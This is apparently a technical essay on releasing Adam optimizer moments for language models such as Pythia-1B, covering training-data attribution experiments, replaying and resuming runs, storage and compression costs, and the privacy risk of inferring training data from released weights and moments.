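The assumption can change the sign of a score. Suppose two parameters still have to move by −3 and +1 to reach their final values, so the squared distance is 10. A batch has one example, with gradient (1, 1), and the learning rate is 0.1. SGD lowers both parameters by 0.1, which reduces the squared distance to 9.62, so the example's contribution is +0.38. If Adam rescales the gradient to (0.5, 2), as in the earlier example, the squared distance rises to 10.14 and the contribution is −0.14.

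Nishida and colleagues checked their use of checkpoints by retraining the smallest model over three stretches of 1,000 steps and saving the parameters at every step. The rank correlation between the scores computed from checkpoints and from every step was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. Both versions assume that each example's update comes from SGD, so the comparison doesn't test that assumption.

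The Pythia-1B moments would let researchers test whether the shift from literature to science still appears after dividing each gradient by the root of the saved second moment. Nishida and colleagues didn't include this model among the six sizes they studied, so someone would first have to repeat their analysis on it. If the shift still appeared after the division, their other results would be more convincing. Even then, an example can bring the parameters closer to their final values without improving any particular output. When Nishida and colleagues used TracIn-style scores, with the loss on one subject at a time as the query, the shift did not appear consistently.

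### Five kinds of study

The simplest use of released moments is correcting an influence score to account for Adam. The table lists four other uses and what else each requires.

| Study | Needed besides the moments | What one snapshot leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Resume training with an example removed | Full-precision weights, later batches in order, code and settings | The effect of examples used before the snapshot |
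| Replay a stretch to recover each example's update | The same, plus random seeds and matching software | Whether the replay followed the original path |
| Correct gradients for Adam | Weights and examples | The moments at other steps |
| Follow curvature through training | Weights and data, to check the estimates | Change over time |
| Exchange moments between runs | Two runs that branched from the same weights | How the result depends on later data |

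### Removing an example and resuming

Researchers have mostly checked attribution for single training steps on very short runs, such as the 48 steps of GPT-2 training that Deng and colleagues used. With a saved training state, they could make the same check in the middle of pretraining:

1. Load the weights and moments of Pythia-1B at, say, step 100,000.
2. Continue training on the original batches, and record the query's value at regular intervals.
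3. Go back to step 100,000 and repeat the run, but leave one example's gradient out of the first batch. Still divide by the original batch size.
4. Compare the two runs at each interval.

The difference directly measures the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. Researchers could compare it with the predictions of AdamW-influence, MAGIC or a plain inner product.

This is affordable for a model of this size. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 1,000 steps of Pythia-1B take about $1.3\times10^{19}$ operations. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed would finish them in about nine hours, which would cost $18 at the Olmo 3 report's price of $2 per hour. Removing a hundred examples one at a time, with one unaltered run for comparison, would cost about $1,800. Continuing each run to the end of training would cost more than 40 times as much.

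The two runs can be compared fairly even if they don't reproduce the original run, because any difference between the new software's rounding and EleutherAI's affects both. Differences between repeated runs on the same computer matter more. Each Pythia batch has 1,024 sequences, so if their gradients are similar, removing one changes Adam's next step by only about 0.0001 of the learning rate, which random rounding differences could easily hide. Researchers would need to make the calculation repeat exactly, or run the unaltered version several times to measure the noise. They could also remove a larger group, such as all the sequences on one subject from 100 consecutive batches.

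The weights need to be in full precision too. Large models are usually trained with 16-bit computations, but a 32-bit copy of the weights is kept for the optimizer to update. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so a weight of 1.003 is rounded to 1. At Pythia-1B's peak learning rate of 0.0003, that rounding error is about as large as ten typical Adam steps. Researchers who resumed training from the saved moments and 16-bit weights would therefore start with a slightly different model.

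A snapshot can't be used to remove anything the model saw earlier, because by step 100,000 the effects of the first 100,000 batches are mixed into the weights and moments. A researcher would have to repeat the experiment from several snapshots to find out whether early examples matter more than late ones. Pythia-1B has 143 evenly spaced snapshots, and an obvious use for them would be to test Wang and colleagues' three phases of influence.

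### Replaying a stretch of the original run

Replaying is a stricter version of the same experiment, because the new calculation has to follow the original run closely to recover what each example did. This can fail even with the right data and code. To provide more frequent checkpoints, Ai2 restarted its billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from the original step 0 and trained it for 37,000 steps, releasing the result as *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*. Ai2 warns that the new checkpoints aren't identical to the original ones, because training at this scale doesn't repeat exactly.

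That rerun needed no saved moments, since both are zero at step 0. Saved moments let a replay start from a later step, which gives differences less time to build up. Checking the replay requires a second, later snapshot. If a replay from step 100,000 reaches step 101,000 with nearly the same weights and moments as the snapshot saved there, the gradients recorded along the way are probably close to the originals.

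Researchers could replay just a short window of training after each snapshot. MAGIC predicted the results of retraining well over windows of 25 to 100 steps in a model trained from scratch, but poorly over 200 or more. A window of 100 steps after each of Pythia-1B's evenly spaced snapshots would cover about a tenth of the run. MAGIC also needs smooth training, and nobody designed Pythia's training to be smooth, so MAGIC's predictions might fail even in short windows. The resume-and-remove experiment would show whether they do.

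Some questions need more frequent checkpoints. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a brief period early in training when a Pythia model does worse than chance at working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The released checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, were too far apart to show when this happened. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* comes from a new run that saved the model every 50 steps during that period, and performance in that run was lowest at step 2,850. If the developer had released the optimizer moments, others could have filled in such gaps by replaying 1,000 or 2,000 steps.

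### Using the moments without further training

The other studies need less computation. To find out how often developers should save the moments, a researcher could score the same examples in three ways: with the second moment from the nearest snapshot, with the one from 10,000 steps earlier, and with no correction for Adam. The researcher could then check which scores best matched the effects measured in the resume-and-remove experiment. If the older moments worked nearly as well, a few saved states might be enough for a whole run.

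The answer could depend on $\beta_2$. With the default of 0.999, a snapshot of the second moment reflects a few thousand steps. Developers of language models often use 0.95 instead, so about 95% of the average comes from the last 60 steps. Snapshots 1,000 steps apart would then share almost no gradients, but they could still be similar if the typical size of the gradients changes slowly. Researchers could check this directly by comparing the 154 saved states.

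The same files would let researchers track how the second moment's accuracy as a rough measure of curvature changes. Li, Dangel and colleagues compared it with the empirical Fisher for particular models, but not over the course of pretraining. At each Pythia-1B snapshot, a researcher could compute the true Fisher from the weights and some of the data, then compare it with the second moment. The moments contain no information about how parameters interact, however many snapshots there are, so they could support only the simplest curvature corrections.

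Two runs that exchange moments should branch from the same saved state. For example, one could train on code and the other on news for 200 steps, before researchers swap either moment and train both runs on the same text. Xu and Takahashi ran such experiments on fine-tuning and very small networks. Repeating them from different points in pretraining would test whether the first moment still carries information about recent data and the second still sets the size of later updates. Swapping moments between PolyPythias runs with different starting weights would make little sense even if the moments were available, because a parameter in one model doesn't correspond to the same parameter in another.

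### Training with reset or outdated moments

Researchers can resume training from weights alone by setting both moments to zero, but the first updates may be far too large. Suppose a parameter's first moment is 0, the square root of its second moment is 1 and the next gradient is 0.1. With the saved moments, Adam moves the parameter by about 1% of the learning rate. With reset moments, it moves the parameter by the full learning rate, a hundred times as far. Increasing the learning rate gradually would make the first updates smaller but would also change the run.

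You can't tell from the model's loss at the restart whether training will continue normally. Kim (2026) changed the weights of a language model without changing its outputs in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*. Some pairs of matrices affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the predictions unchanged but changes how training proceeds. Suppose a model's output is $ab$, and Adam's first step lowers both parameters by 0.1. From $a=b=1$ the output falls to 0.81, while from $a=2$ and $b=0.5$ it falls to 0.76.

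Kim trained a model with 124 million parameters for 10,000 steps, then reset the optimizer and continued for 5,000 more steps, with and without rescaling the weights. The final perplexity was 24.62 with rescaling and 20.84 without it, although the two models' losses were almost the same at the restart. Both runs reset the moments, so the gap measures the effect of rescaling, not of losing the moments. In a smaller model, Kim kept the moments and adjusted them to match the rescaled weights, and a gap of 0.06 remained. Released moments should therefore come with the exact weights they belong to, in the original training format.

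Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) found less harm from outdated moments in *LLMTailor*. They wanted to save half of a model's layers at a time, so a restart had to combine two checkpoints. They took the weights and moments of every other layer from the current checkpoint and those of the remaining layers from the previous one. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with checkpoints 50 steps apart, the final losses matched those of uninterrupted fine-tuning to two decimal places, and scores on five tests changed by at most two points.

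This is reassuring for anyone recovering from a crash, but it is weak evidence for attribution, because two models can have the same average loss while their parameters differ by much more than a single example would change them. As in the resume-and-remove experiment, outdated moments would matter less if both runs started from them. The result would then be correct for a run that differs slightly from the original.

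When the data order is public, a researcher could also approximate missing moments by running the batches just before a checkpoint through its saved weights, without updating them, and averaging the gradients and their squares. If $\beta_2$ is 0.95, 100 batches would supply over 99% of the weight in both averages. If it is 0.999, they would supply only about 10% of the second moment, and going back thousands of steps would include batches originally processed with quite different weights. The gradients would be slightly wrong in either case. Pythia-1B would be a good model for testing this method because the results could be compared with the true moments. If the method worked well, there would be less reason to release the moments of similar models.

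### Storing and compressing the moments

Adam's two moments take eight bytes per parameter when stored as 32-bit numbers, or 56 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. The 32-bit copy of the weights takes another 28 GB and the 16-bit weights 14 GB. The total of 98 GB is seven times the size of the 16-bit weights alone, which is the minimum ratio Sun and colleagues give for a full checkpoint. The ratio is similar for an older EleutherAI model with 20 billion parameters, which is a 39 GB download without the optimizer states and 268 GB with them, according to documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms.

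For Pythia, the exact parameter counts give these sizes for the moments alone:

| Model | One snapshot | 154 snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.56 GB | 87 GB |
| Pythia-1B | 8.1 GB | 1.2 TB |
| Pythia-6.9B | 55 GB | 8.4 TB |
| Pythia-12B | 95 GB | 14.6 TB |

Moments for all 16 models at every saved step would take up about 60 terabytes, less than the 87 terabytes of gradients that Chang and colleagues stored for one model. Developers already save full checkpoints during training to recover from failures. The extra cost is mostly for storing the files and letting others download them, and it is small compared with the cost of training. Releasing 20 snapshots spread over the run instead of 154 would reduce this cost and still be enough for many of these experiments.

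Compression could further reduce the size of the released optimizer states, but small errors in the second moment can have large effects on Adam's step. Suppose a parameter's first moment is 0.00002 and its second moment is a billionth, and ignore the next gradient. Adam's step is then 0.63 times the learning rate. If rounding halves the second moment, an error of half a billionth, the step grows to 0.89 times the learning rate.

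In *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore check the resulting update rather than the moments. They store each moment in eight bits, decode it and calculate how much the next update could change for any gradient within a set range. If the change could exceed 1% of the learning rate, they store that parameter's moments exactly. On average, the method shrank the moments by 69.5% for a language model with 125 million parameters and by 71.9% for an image classifier. A 69.5% saving would reduce 56 GB of moments to about 17 GB.

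The guarantee covers only the first update after a restart, and it doesn't cover AdamW's weight decay. When Zhang and colleagues continued training for 100 more updates, the language model's loss stayed within about 0.0001 of the uncompressed run's on average, and the image classifier's loss differed by up to 0.009. They haven't tested models with billions of parameters.

An error of 1% of the learning rate is about a hundred times the effect that removing one sequence from a Pythia batch would have on the next step. Compressed moments are therefore unsuitable for reproducing the original run exactly, but they should be good enough for resume-and-remove experiments, where both runs start from the same compressed state.

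### Privacy

Researchers can already infer something about a model's training data from its weights. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) consider a model whose developer publishes the weights before and after fine-tuning but keeps the fine-tuning data secret. Their method, SELECT, searches a collection of public text for examples whose gradients add up to the direction the weights moved. For classification, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

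A model trained on 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen this way sorted news stories by subject with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. On another task, training on the selected text lowered a Llama model's perplexity from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data. The selected texts were not much closer to the private training texts in vocabulary or meaning than random texts were. An attacker could therefore reproduce much of the fine-tuning's effect without recovering any private document.

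Morris and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which optimizer the developer used, but their method doesn't use the optimizer's moments, so their results don't measure the extra risk from releasing them. Releasing them would probably help an attacker. Adam moves parameters in a different direction from the gradient, which makes SELECT's comparison less accurate, and an attacker with the second moment could partly correct for this by multiplying each parameter's movement by the square root of its second moment.

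The moments can also show which words were in the data. Many language models have a separate row of parameters for each input token, and a row's gradient is zero for any batch that doesn't contain the token. After a short fine-tuning run on private data, a second moment above zero in a rare name's row would show that the name had appeared in that data. The weights may show this too, but a small change in them can disappear when the developer rounds them to 16 bits.

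The first moment reveals the most about the last few dozen batches. Each Pythia pretraining batch contains about two million tokens, so one person's text would be hard to separate out. The privacy risk could be much greater in fine-tuning, which often uses batches of only a few examples, sometimes from medical or other personal records.

Optimizer moments are most useful for attribution when the training data are public, because every study described here also needs the training examples. For Pythia, releasing the moments adds almost no privacy risk, since anyone can already download the text. A developer who releases moments but keeps the data secret would take on more risk, and outside researchers could do much less with the release.
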